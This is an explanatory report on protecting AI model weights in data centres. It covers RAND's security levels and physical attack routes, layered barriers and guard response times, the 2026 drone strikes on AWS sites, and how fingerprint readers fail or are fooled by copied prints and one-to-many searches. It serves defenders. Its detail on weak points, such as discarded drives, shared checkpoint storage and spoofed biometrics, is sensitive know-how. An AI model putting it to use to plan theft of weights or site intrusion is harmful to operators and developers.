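# Physical and technical security of data centres that hold AI model weights, and the weaknesses of fingerprint and keypad entry

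## What is there to protect, and from whom?

The physical security of AI data centres consists of the barriers, locks, guards and rules that keep unauthorised people away from the machines that train and run AI models. An AI data centre has much in common with any other large server building and differs mainly in the value of one kind of file, the model weights. These are the very long list of numbers produced by training a large model, and anyone with a full copy can run the model without having paid for the training and without the developer watching.

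*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights deserve more protection than a developer's other files. Reproducing them takes the data, algorithms and computing power used in training, which RAND reported had cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and knowledge of the architecture (how the weights fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal. These are 2024 prices, but the gap between the costs of training and running a model is so wide that newer figures would hardly change the argument.

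Guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. If the developer keeps the weights private, a leak is permanent. RAND counted at least one such leak, arguably two, involving models that were among the most capable of their time, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### How big a copy is, and where the copies are

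The size of a model on disk is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, which is two bytes per parameter, so for a model with one trillion parameters:

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{terabytes}$$

Two terabytes fits on one ordinary drive. The figure may be high for a given parameter count, because *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a move towards 8-bit formats, which would halve it to 1 terabyte.

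Training produces larger files. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a run can resume after a fault. It normally includes the optimiser state, which is several extra numbers per parameter that the training procedure uses to calculate its next adjustment. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the 16-bit weights at 2 bytes per parameter and the full training snapshot at 14, which makes 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the figure includes the high-precision master copy and the optimiser's numbers but not the 16-bit working copy, which would add 140 gigabytes. The optimiser state makes up most of the file, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that training cannot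 restart properly without it. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard it, and so needs to take only about a seventh of the checkpoint.

RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. This seems right for theft over a network, since terabytes take time to move and a limit on outgoing data can slow the transfer further. Size offers much less protection against a person who walks out with a drive.

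Copies of a model's weights are held in several places. While the model runs, its weights are in the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model is spread over many chips, so a single chip may hold only a slice, but each group of machines that serves customers must hold a complete copy. More customers therefore mean more complete copies. Guo and Tomlinson describe the next layers of storage as fast local drives inside the servers, then shared file and object storage, which many servers can reach and which also suits backups.

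Checkpointing adds more copies of the weights, and it happens often because large training runs are often interrupted. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3 in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. Their system keeps recent changes in a machine's memory, duplicates them in the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, and sends complete snapshots to remote storage less often. Each processor saves its own shard of the model, so somebody who pulled a drive out of one server might get a fraction of the weights. RAND treats the usefulness of a fraction as an open question when discussing attacks that infer weights from a model's answers, and the same question applies here. The shared storage has all the shards, which probably makes it the best target in the building for a thief.

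Weights can also be stolen from copies that nobody is tracking, which may be outside the secured area. RAND lists backups, researchers' local copies, checkpoints left over from training and "temporary" copies kept after they were needed. Its examples come from other fields. Thieves took a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held records on 17.5 million people; a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street with the airport's security arrangements on it, unencrypted; several companies disposed of hard drives without destroying the data. Disks often fail in large AI data centres, so drives are regularly removed from the racks, and any weights on a discarded drive can be stolen if it is still readable. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on staff devices, and gathering all copies into a few monitored systems.

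Encryption gives only partial protection. It makes a stolen drive useless to a thief who lacks the key, but RAND warns that an intruder who reaches a machine can leave something behind that collects keys or data when a legitimate user next logs in. Weights must also be readable to the chip that computes with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted outside a protected region of the processor, even while a program is using the data. In mid-2024, RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing was important but considered it not yet ready for production.

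### Theft, tampering and destruction

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study, names three threats to AI systems: theft, malicious modification and sabotage. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, which can be a forgotten one. Someone tampering with the weights must change the particular copy that the developer will go on to use, without being noticed. Destroying the weights means reaching every copy, but an attacker who only wants to stop the service can target the power or cooling instead.

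An additional backup at another site protects very well against fire and sabotage, but it also gives thieves one more place to steal from. Tampering calls for a third kind of defence, such as frequently comparing systems against a known good configuration, because the victim may otherwise never learn of it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime. The flaw does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

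The literature covers the three aims unevenly. RAND's study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not integrity or availability. Guo and Tomlinson include sabotage, poisoned data and denial of service, but they cover only the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a companion effort.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the current vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and 6 national security officials, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a route by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. The team included a route if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for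 cases that are not public. The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker against an average technology company with only commonplace defences.

The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A countermeasure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack route it addresses. The table lists the attackers for each level and the physical protections for the weights that RAND's benchmark adds at that level.

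| Level | Attackers that the system can likely thwart | Physical protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Housing in a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and for unauthorised devices |
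| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | More guarding, a log of every access, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (a plausible claim rather than a likely one) | Still more guarding, supervision of everyone inside, rigorous device inspections |

SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the benchmark also requires independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and separate work has since examined its requirements.

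These levels are based on careful expert judgement, and RAND says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Physical intrusion was also among the topics on which estimates varied most, but estimates for ordinary hacking varied little. A statement such as "this site meets SL3" therefore describes the measures in place, and is weaker evidence about who would be kept out.

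RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the framework to the ideas behind the models, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. The difference between ideas and weights matters for physical security because a person can give away an insight in a brief conversation, whereas weights are digital and need some medium to carry them out.

### Seven physical routes

RAND divides one of the nine categories, unauthorised physical access, into seven routes. The first is direct access to a sensitive machine, either by breaking in or by having a plausible reason to be there, as cleaners and maintenance workers of any kind do. Attackers posing as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed devices that record keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

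An attacker can also stay outside and plant a device, typically a USB stick, for an employee to find and plug in. RAND traces a 2008 infection of US Department of Defense computers to a stick found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. The third route is to target devices in other locations, such as a laptop in a hotel room, at an airport or at home.

The fourth route is to evade the access control system, meaning the digital locks, cameras and alarms at the entrance. RAND's cases include flaws in several makes of hotel lock and the takeover of hundreds of thousands of networked security cameras made by Verkada. An intruder who controls the cameras can learn which areas they don't cover. The fifth route, for someone who has already reached the equipment, is to defeat protections built into the hardware, for instance by recovering remnants of data from memory chips. RAND thinks this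 probably takes a large organisation.

The last two involve force. Armed robbers in Chicago incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment from a data facility that intruders had already entered three times in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND attributes military takeover only to states and exceptionally large criminal organisations, and notes that it would probably provoke retaliation. The threat of retaliation deters foreign governments, but RAND expects companies to have a significantly harder time against a government willing to use force on its own soil.

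These incidents show that the routes exist, but because none involved AI weights, they don't show how often anyone will try them on an AI company. The study's closest figure to a base rate is that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches had some physical element, under a definition that may be broader than RAND's.

### From the card to the open door

The fourth route is the one that depends on readers and keypads, which are part of an access control system. Stockenreitner and Schober, researchers at the security firm SEC Consult, describe in *Hands-Free Lockpicking* a system design that they say fits almost all manufacturers. It has four main parts: the reader beside the door, the controller nearby, the lock, and a central server with the management software.

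Suppose a technician wants to enter a data hall, the room that holds the racks of servers and storage. An administrator has already enrolled her on the server by creating a profile, assigning a card to it and specifying which doors she may open and when. She holds the card to the reader. In many systems the reader only picks up the card's identification number. Better systems also require the card to answer a challenge, which shows that it holds a secret rather than just repeating a number. The reader passes the result to the controller.

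The controller checks the request against the user's permissions, either with the server or on its own, and signals the lock to release if they allow entry. It also logs the attempt. Some locks work without a permanent connection. They compare the credential with a list in local memory and deliver their logs later. Because the controller releases the lock, it has to be on the secure side of the wall. The reader on the outside can be a fairly simple device that only relays what it receives, as it is in one configuration of the product that the two researchers examined. With other wiring, the reader takes part in the authorisation check, so its exposed position matters more.

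So far the technician has proved only that she has the card. Security engineers distinguish three kinds of proof, called factors: something held, such as the card; something known, such as a code; and something bodily, such as a fingerprint. A sensitive room may require a second factor. She might type a code on a keypad for the controller to check, or place her finger on a biometric reader, which compares it with a template, a stored description of the print taken at enrolment. If the two factors are of different kinds, a thief who finds her card or a colleague who has watched her type the code still lacks the other factor. Two cards would give less protection, because she could lose both with her wallet.

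When the lock releases, the log records that the cardholder's credentials opened the door at a certain time. The card, the controller and the lock cannot detect whether someone else used those credentials, or how many people went through before the door closed.

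## What stands between the site boundary and the racks?

Data centres surround their racks with several barriers, one inside the other, so that a door opened with a borrowed card leads only to another locked door. Each barrier should slow intruders down and reveal their presence. Detection matters as much as delay, because an unnoticed intruder with enough time and tools can get through any fence, wall or lock.

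Industry guidance on arranging these barriers is still general. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in 2026 as groundwork for more detailed advice, has twelve short entries. On design, the association recommends involving security staff before anyone buys land, building security in from the start, overlapping the layers, and having protections on by default. On access, it recommends giving people only the entry rights their work requires, trusting nobody automatically, and adding no more inconvenience than the risk justifies. It also asks operators to monitor and improve their controls, use fewer systems and suppliers, base spending on formal risk assessments, plan for failure, and leave room for change.

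This is sensible advice, but it gives no figures for how long a wall should keep an intruder out or how soon guards should arrive. Two of the principles also conflict. The association wants each layer to compensate for the failure of another, but it also recommends using fewer brands because they are easier to maintain. If every door from the lobby to the cage uses the same model of reader, one flaw may let an intruder through all of them. Using different products at the outer and inner doors means more upkeep, but is probably worth it where the racks hold model weights.

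### From the land to the lobby

The choice of site limits later security choices. The Security Industry Association tells owners to consider threats, present and future neighbours, and the local jurisdiction before signing a lease. A remote site has room for a wide empty strip where a person on foot is easy to see, but the police may be half an hour away. In a city, help is closer, but the fence may stand only a few metres from the wall. Natural hazards also matter. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the think tank American Security Project, cites an analysis that found 79 percent of 97 data centre markets were exposed to acute risks such as flooding, extreme wind and wildfire. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Data Center Security* (2026), advises American developers to check how close a site is to listed military installations, because proximity can bring foreign investment in the site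 under government review.

An ordinary fence delays a determined climber by only seconds. Its main use is to make it clear that anyone who crosses it meant to. Vibration sensors on the mesh, buried sensor cables, radar or thermal cameras can raise an alarm while the intruder is still outside the building. Bollards, ditches and heavy gates stop vehicles from ramming the walls. They also keep vehicle bombs at a distance, and because blast pressure falls steeply with distance, empty ground can protect a building better than a thicker wall. Large sites often have two gates in a row that never open at the same time, so that guards can check a lorry while it stands between them.

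The building usually has solid walls and few windows, so its weak points are doors, roof hatches and ventilation openings. Reception staff check visitors against a list of expected names and hand them over to an escort. Because people must be able to leave quickly in a fire, doors on escape routes open freely from the inside and need their own alarms. Guards should assume that the building may be partly unlocked during a fire alarm.

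### Through the vestibule to the rack

Tailgating means following an authorised person through a door without showing a credential. It takes little skill, since many people will hold a door for someone whose hands are full.

The usual way to stop one person from following another in is an entry vestibule, a small space between two interlocked doors that admits one person at a time. A technician shows her card at the outer door, steps in and waits for it to close. Sensors in the floor or ceiling check that she is alone before the inner door will accept her code or fingerprint. If a second person has squeezed in, the inner door stays shut and an alarm alerts the guards.

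Vestibules that admit one person at a time cause queues. If each passage took 15 seconds (an illustrative figure), one vestibule would admit four people a minute, and a shift of 60 would take 15 minutes to enter. People who wait that long every morning will look for a side door, and managers will be tempted to make the sensors more lenient. Adding another vestibule or reducing the number of people who need to go in is safer. Wheelchairs and equipment trolleys need a separate, guarded entrance, because a vestibule large enough for them also fits two people.

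Far fewer people work in the data hall than in the rest of the building, so its door should have a much shorter list of authorised users. The hall's walls should run from the structural floor to the slab above. Otherwise an intruder may be able to bypass the locked door through the space under a raised floor or above a suspended ceiling.

A cage is a mesh enclosure around one group of racks inside the hall. It matters most in a building where several companies rent space, because the other tenants' technicians are allowed in the hall. A cage needs a roof, and its mesh has to continue below a raised floor.

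The last barrier is the locked rack. Cabinet locks tend to be weak, and drives often slide out of the front so that technicians can replace them quickly. A switch that records each opening may therefore protect more than the lock does, if someone checks the record against the day's work orders. Drive failure alerts may help in the same way if they go to the security desk as well as to the repair team. Otherwise, because drives fail so often, a stolen drive may look like another fault.

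### Loading docks, plant rooms and cable routes

Server racks and crates of spare parts do not fit through a one-person vestibule, so they arrive at a loading dock. The dock has a wide door, a steady flow of drivers whom the guards don't know, and heavy traffic whenever the operator installs new machines. At a good dock, as in the vestibule, the outer shutter and the inner door never open together. Staff check each delivery against an order in the room between them while the driver stays outside. Outgoing goods need the same attention, because a discarded drive may hold the weights and the dock is the last place to compare its serial number with the disposal list.

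Plant rooms house the generators, batteries, pumps and chillers. They hold no weights but are an obvious target for sabotage, and some of the equipment stands outdoors, where the fence may be its only protection. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other exposed equipment. A saboteur may not need to enter the building, because the equipment's controllers are often on a network. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to discard stock.

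A thief would mainly use a plant room as a way in, because a service corridor from the pumps to the data hall can bypass every check at the front. Such a corridor needs the same controls as the main entrance.

Power and fibre-optic cables cross the boundary through ducts and underground chambers, some of them under public land. Running the cables along two well-separated routes prevents a single excavator or saboteur from cutting off the site. The fibres between buildings also carry model weights whenever the machines copy a checkpoint, and no guard patrols them, so the data must be encrypted. The alarm system must constantly monitor its own cables so that cutting one triggers an alarm.

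### Whether the guards arrive in time

Sensors alert guards to a possible intrusion, and cameras help them decide whether the cause was an intruder or a fox. If nobody is watching a camera, its footage helps only with the investigation afterwards. False alarms are a serious problem because they make guards less attentive. If 100 sensors each gave one false alarm every ten days (invented figures), guards would have to check ten a day, and after a month of finding nothing they might respond more slowly.

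Physical protection works if the delay that still lies ahead of the intruder at the first alarm is longer than the time the guards need. The following figures are invented. The fence takes an intruder 30 seconds, the building entrance 120, the cage 90 and the rack 60:

$$30 + 120 + 90 + 60 = 300\ \text{seconds}$$

The guards need 240 seconds to check the alarm and reach the rack. Each row below assumes that the alarm sounds as the intruder starts on that barrier, and ignores walking time.

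| First alarm | Delay still ahead | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 300 seconds | 60 seconds early |
| Building entrance | 270 seconds | 30 seconds early |
| Cage | 150 seconds | 90 seconds late |
| Rack | 60 seconds | 180 seconds late |

The entrance is the last place where an alarm gives the guards enough time to arrive. An expensive sensor on the cage would not change the outcome, but a stronger cage or a guard post nearer to the hall would. The sensors at the two outer barriers back each other up. If the fence sensor detects 90 percent of intruders and the entrance sensor independently detects 80 percent, only 2 percent get past both undetected (0.1 × 0.2), so the guards arrive in time in 98 percent of cases.

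Now suppose the intruder fools the fingerprint reader at the entrance or types a code he has learned. This removes 120 seconds of delay, and no alarm sounds there because the system records a valid entry. Even if the fence sensor detected him, only 180 seconds of delay remain, and the guards arrive a minute late. If he came through the gate as an expected visitor, the first alarm is at the cage, and the guards arrive 90 seconds late. The failure of this one entrance check cuts the chance of a timely response from 98 percent to zero, even though every other barrier is as strong as before.

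In the example, sabotage is harder to stop than theft, because an intruder who wants to smash a rack or attach a device to it only has to reach it, while a thief also has to get out with the drive. Guards who arrive late may still catch the thief at the exit if they lock the site down. Exit searches are therefore worthwhile, though they don't stop an intruder from sending the data out over a network.

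Response time should be measured until the arrival of people who can stop the intruder. An unarmed guard can verify an alarm and close doors, but against armed attackers the site has to wait for the police. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that American police chiefs and sheriffs should have a say in the planning and that the industry should support their training and preparation for emergencies. That seems right, because officers who have never seen the site will lose minutes at the gate. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) mentions violence away from the sites as well, with shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data centre.

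Nobody outside the industry can say how often such protection fails, because operators rarely report intrusions and no rule requires them to, according to the American Security Project. In a survey the think tank cites, 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024, but these figures measure opinion rather than the number of intrusions.

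### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones flew over all of these layers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, said that the drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It counts all three facilities as targets, but Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a Slovenian report, says it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

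According to AWS, the strikes damaged the structures and cut the power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, cites an internal document obtained by Business Insider. In the worst-hit UAE building, 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected, water had come in, and the cooling had failed. The second building had a small fire. If these second-hand figures are roughly right, the loss of power and cooling probably did more to stop the service than the destruction of servers. Delo reports that bank payments and ride-hailing were among the services disrupted.

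Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep copies in several. According to Centrum.cz, the zones of a region are within about 100 kilometres of one another, which is enough separation for a fire or a failed generator but not for a war. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

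On 15 September, AWS announced that any data customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones, was permanently lost. Markovic reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones and that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, had moved to another region overnight and announced full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz.

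EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 26 October that AWS still could not restore access in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and had promised news "in the coming months", with an update on Bahrain due in early 2027. Iranian officials had renewed their threats against AI and data companies in the region.

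These losses involved cloud customers' data in general, and the published accounts do not mention model weights. But a developer whose only checkpoint was in an affected zone would have lost it in the same way.

### Copies that survive, and copies that leak

Distant copies protect against the destruction of a data centre. When a Russian attack destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's Kyiv data centre on 23 September 2026, only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports this in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article.

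Each extra copy of the weights is also another target for thieves, so the number to keep depends on the odds of destruction and theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over some period each site has a 5 percent chance of destruction and a 2 percent chance of a successful theft, that the sites are independent, and that each holds one full copy.

| Sites with a full copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
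|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | about 4% |
| 3 | about 0.01% | about 6% |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss, while a third removes almost nothing more and still adds about two percentage points to the risk of theft. This assumes that the sites fail independently, which the Bahrain zones did not, since the same war reached both. A developer therefore gains more from two sites in different parts of the world than from four in the same region.

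A backup kept only for recovery can also be much harder to steal than a working copy, because it can stay encrypted and disconnected. The Security Industry Association recommends isolating backup systems from the main ones. The decryption key has to be stored elsewhere, and it has to survive too, because the backup is useless without it. The developer can split the key between several people so that, say, any three of five can rebuild it. The conflict between survival and secrecy remains, but a key is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights and much easier to guard.

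EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus over a network of sites around the country. A single strike would do less harm, but each new site would need its own fence, loading dock and guards, and might well hold another complete copy of the model weights.

### Who may stop a drone, and who pays

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, tells Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centres deal with restricting physical access. In the Council's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, he explains that data centres are hard to defend against attack from the air because they are very large, cannot move, and depend on systems that have to work together. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, while the original plan for the UAE campus covered ten square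 miles.

Warning time is also short. A drone flying at an illustrative 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second, so an operator who detects it five kilometres away has 100 seconds before it arrives, and fences and cages do not add to that time. If nobody on site is allowed to intervene, the alarm is useful mainly for getting staff into shelter.

The easiest measures are passive. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory organisation, suggests to Stokel-Walker that operators put screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and hang nets or screens to obscure the view from above. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect approaching drones, though some newer drones send no radio signals that sensors could pick up. Building underground is a much more extensive measure, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that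 the UAE is considering it.

Russia has taken a similar approach since Ukrainian drones hit five of its data centres in October 2026. According to TechRadar's Swedish-language report *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026), the digital ministry has recommended nets, jammers, camouflage and underground construction, and classifies sites as strategic, economic or corporate. An investment director quoted in the report estimates that protective structures, nets, sensors and spare connections would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a facility, and considers this cheap compared with losing 87 percent of the facility's value.

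His comparison leaves out how likely a hit is. If the protection were perfect and a facility were worth what it cost to build, a 10 percent surcharge would pay for itself only where the chance of such a loss over the site's lifetime exceeded

$$\frac{10}{87} \approx 11.5\ \text{percent}$$

At 5 percent, the threshold is just under 6 percent. An owner near Moscow may well think a net is worth buying at those odds, but one in a country at peace probably won't, and a net will not stop every drone. If a government wants such protection because the wider economy depends on the site, it will probably have to require it or help pay for it.

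In the United States, private operators have little authority to stop drones. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids jamming them or shooting them down without official permission. A rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed on 6 May 2026 would let owners of critical sites apply for a ban on drone flights overhead. The FAA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, lists information technology among the 16 eligible sectors. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), applicants would have to show that an attack could have a debilitating effect on a region or the nation. This may be hard to show for a site that only trains models.

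The proposed ban on drone flights would not physically stop a drone or give the owner any new power to detect or disable one. Owners could call the police, who could find the pilot using the drone's Remote ID, an identification signal. That should help against careless hobbyists, but an attacker has no reason to broadcast the signal. The standard ban would usually end at the property line and at a height of 400 feet, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so a fast drone would break the rule only seconds before it reached the building.

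Government responsibility is also unsettled. The American Security Project says that no federal agency is in charge of analysing the risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack, because data centres are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own. It wants Congress to make AI data centres the seventeenth such sector and to set minimum standards for their physical security. It also calls for an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside $500 billion for computing capacity. Applied to that $500 billion, the Russian estimate of 5 to 10 percent comes to $25 billion to $50 billion. The comparison is rough, but $2 billion could not harden more than a few sites against attack from the air.

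The American Security Project finds no legal framework that defines what protection the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable when an attack disrupts them. EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs in the Gulf have risen sharply. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, and Delo reports that it has stopped charging customers for services in the affected areas.

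## How can a fingerprint reader be wrong or be fooled?

An intruder can get past a fingerprint reader if the software mistakes his print for an employee's, or if he presents a copy of an employee's print. Most published error rates cover only the first case, so a reader with very low error rates may still accept a copy.

### From a finger to a match score

A fingerprint reader first captures an image of the ridges on a fingertip. Optical sensors photograph the ridges, capacitive sensors measure small electrical differences where the skin touches the surface, and ultrasonic sensors use echoes. Software then finds the minutiae, which are the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and stores the position, direction and type of each one in a list called the template.

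At the door, the software makes a new list of minutiae and compares it with the stored one. A widely used open-source program from NIST measures the distances and angles between pairs of minutiae within each print, looks for pairs that agree across the two prints, and turns the amount of agreement into a match score (Shen, Ma and colleagues, *FingerFaker*, 2023).

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the finger lands at a different angle or has a new cut. The software therefore accepts any match score above a threshold and has to tolerate much missing detail. When Shen and colleagues removed minutiae at random from 5,800 prints, 24 remaining minutiae were enough for every print to match its full version, even at a strict threshold. This tolerance also means that an imperfect forgery can be accepted.

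The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same finger that it wrongly rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, as the biometrics company Aware notes in its white paper *What Are Biometrics?* The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

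| Threshold | Strangers accepted, per 10,000 comparisons | Rightful users rejected, per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 15 |
| 50 | 1 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 120 |

No threshold prevents both false rejections and false acceptances, because a smudged scan of the right finger can score lower than a scan of a stranger's finger. Only clearer images, better software or scanning more fingers can better separate the scores of authorised users from those of strangers.

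NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5 percent. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST wrote these rules for logging in over a network, but they are a reasonable minimum for doors too.

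Proving such a low rate takes a large test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies log-in technology, sets out its method in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its fuller test uses 245 subjects, where several fingers of one person may count separately. They can form 29,890 different pairs:

$$\frac{245 \times 244}{2} = 29{,}890$$

If none of these pairs matched, and if the comparisons were independent, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no worse than about 1 in 10,000. The smaller test has 25 subjects, which make only 300 pairs. In this test, the laboratory checks for a rate of 1 percent, and the manufacturer supports the 1 in 10,000 figure with its own data. A buyer who sees "1 in 10,000" on a data sheet should ask who measured it and on how many people.

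Error rates can be counted per comparison or per transaction, and the two are not interchangeable. The FIDO Alliance counts false accepts and false rejects per transaction, which may include several tries. Extra tries let in more authorised users but also give an impostor more chances.

### Checking one person or searching everyone

If the technician shows her card first, the system compares her fingerprint only with her own template. If she only touches the sensor, the system has to search the templates of everyone enrolled, and a stranger gets in if his print resembles any of them.

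With 500 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a search wrongly accepts a stranger is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9 percent. This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because some prints resemble others more than most do. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of comparisons, with NIST's old limit alongside.

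| Templates compared | Stranger accepted at 1 in 10,000 | Stranger accepted at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% |

A stranger can also try several fingers. If he tries five against the templates of all 500 people, the system makes 2,500 comparisons and his chance of being accepted rises to about 22 percent. If the reader checks the five fingers against only one cardholder's template, his chance is 0.05 percent. He needs no skill or equipment, and the reader may be working as specified.

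To bring the chance of a false match in a search back down to 1 in 10,000, the operator would need a false match rate of about 1 in 5 million for each comparison. Raising the threshold that far would turn away many more employees. Aware notes that searches need more data and better images than one-to-one checks, for example several fingers per person. At the door of a data hall, asking for a card first is much simpler. It also helps keep the entry log accurate, since a search can let an employee in under a colleague's name.

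### Copied fingerprints

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an artefact, such as a copied fingerprint, in place of the real person. The false match rate measures how often a reader accepts a stranger who uses his own finger without trying to deceive it. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate gives no information about how a system behaves under a dedicated attack.

*Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) made the problem widely known. It reported tests of copied fingers on commercial readers. Five people made hundreds of attempts on 11 devices, according to Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002). Copies taken directly from a cooperating person's finger succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time, and copies made from extracted prints about 67 percent, as cited in Brooks's *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Biometric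 Readers Using an Applied Defeat Evaluation Methodology* (2010).

A press report that the mailing list Information Security News circulated in May 2002 stresses that the copies were cheap and could be made without a specialised laboratory. In it, Vance Bjorn of the manufacturer Digital Persona replies that the process was fairly elaborate, had worked in a laboratory, and left manufacturers many possible countermeasures. He was right about the countermeasures, but later tests show that manufacturers have applied them unevenly.

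Brooks's own study is more relevant to doors. He tested four commercial readers of a kind already used at critical infrastructure: two optical fingerprint readers, one ultrasonic fingerprint reader, and one optical reader that scans the back of the hand. Three of the four had some form of live detection, which checks that the sensor is touching a living body. Copies worn over a living finger were the most effective attack and got past the live detection. None of the fingerprint readers accepted a flat image as a match for a real print on file, but one let the testers enrol an image and then accepted it. The back-of-hand reader enrolled and accepted a piece of cardboard.

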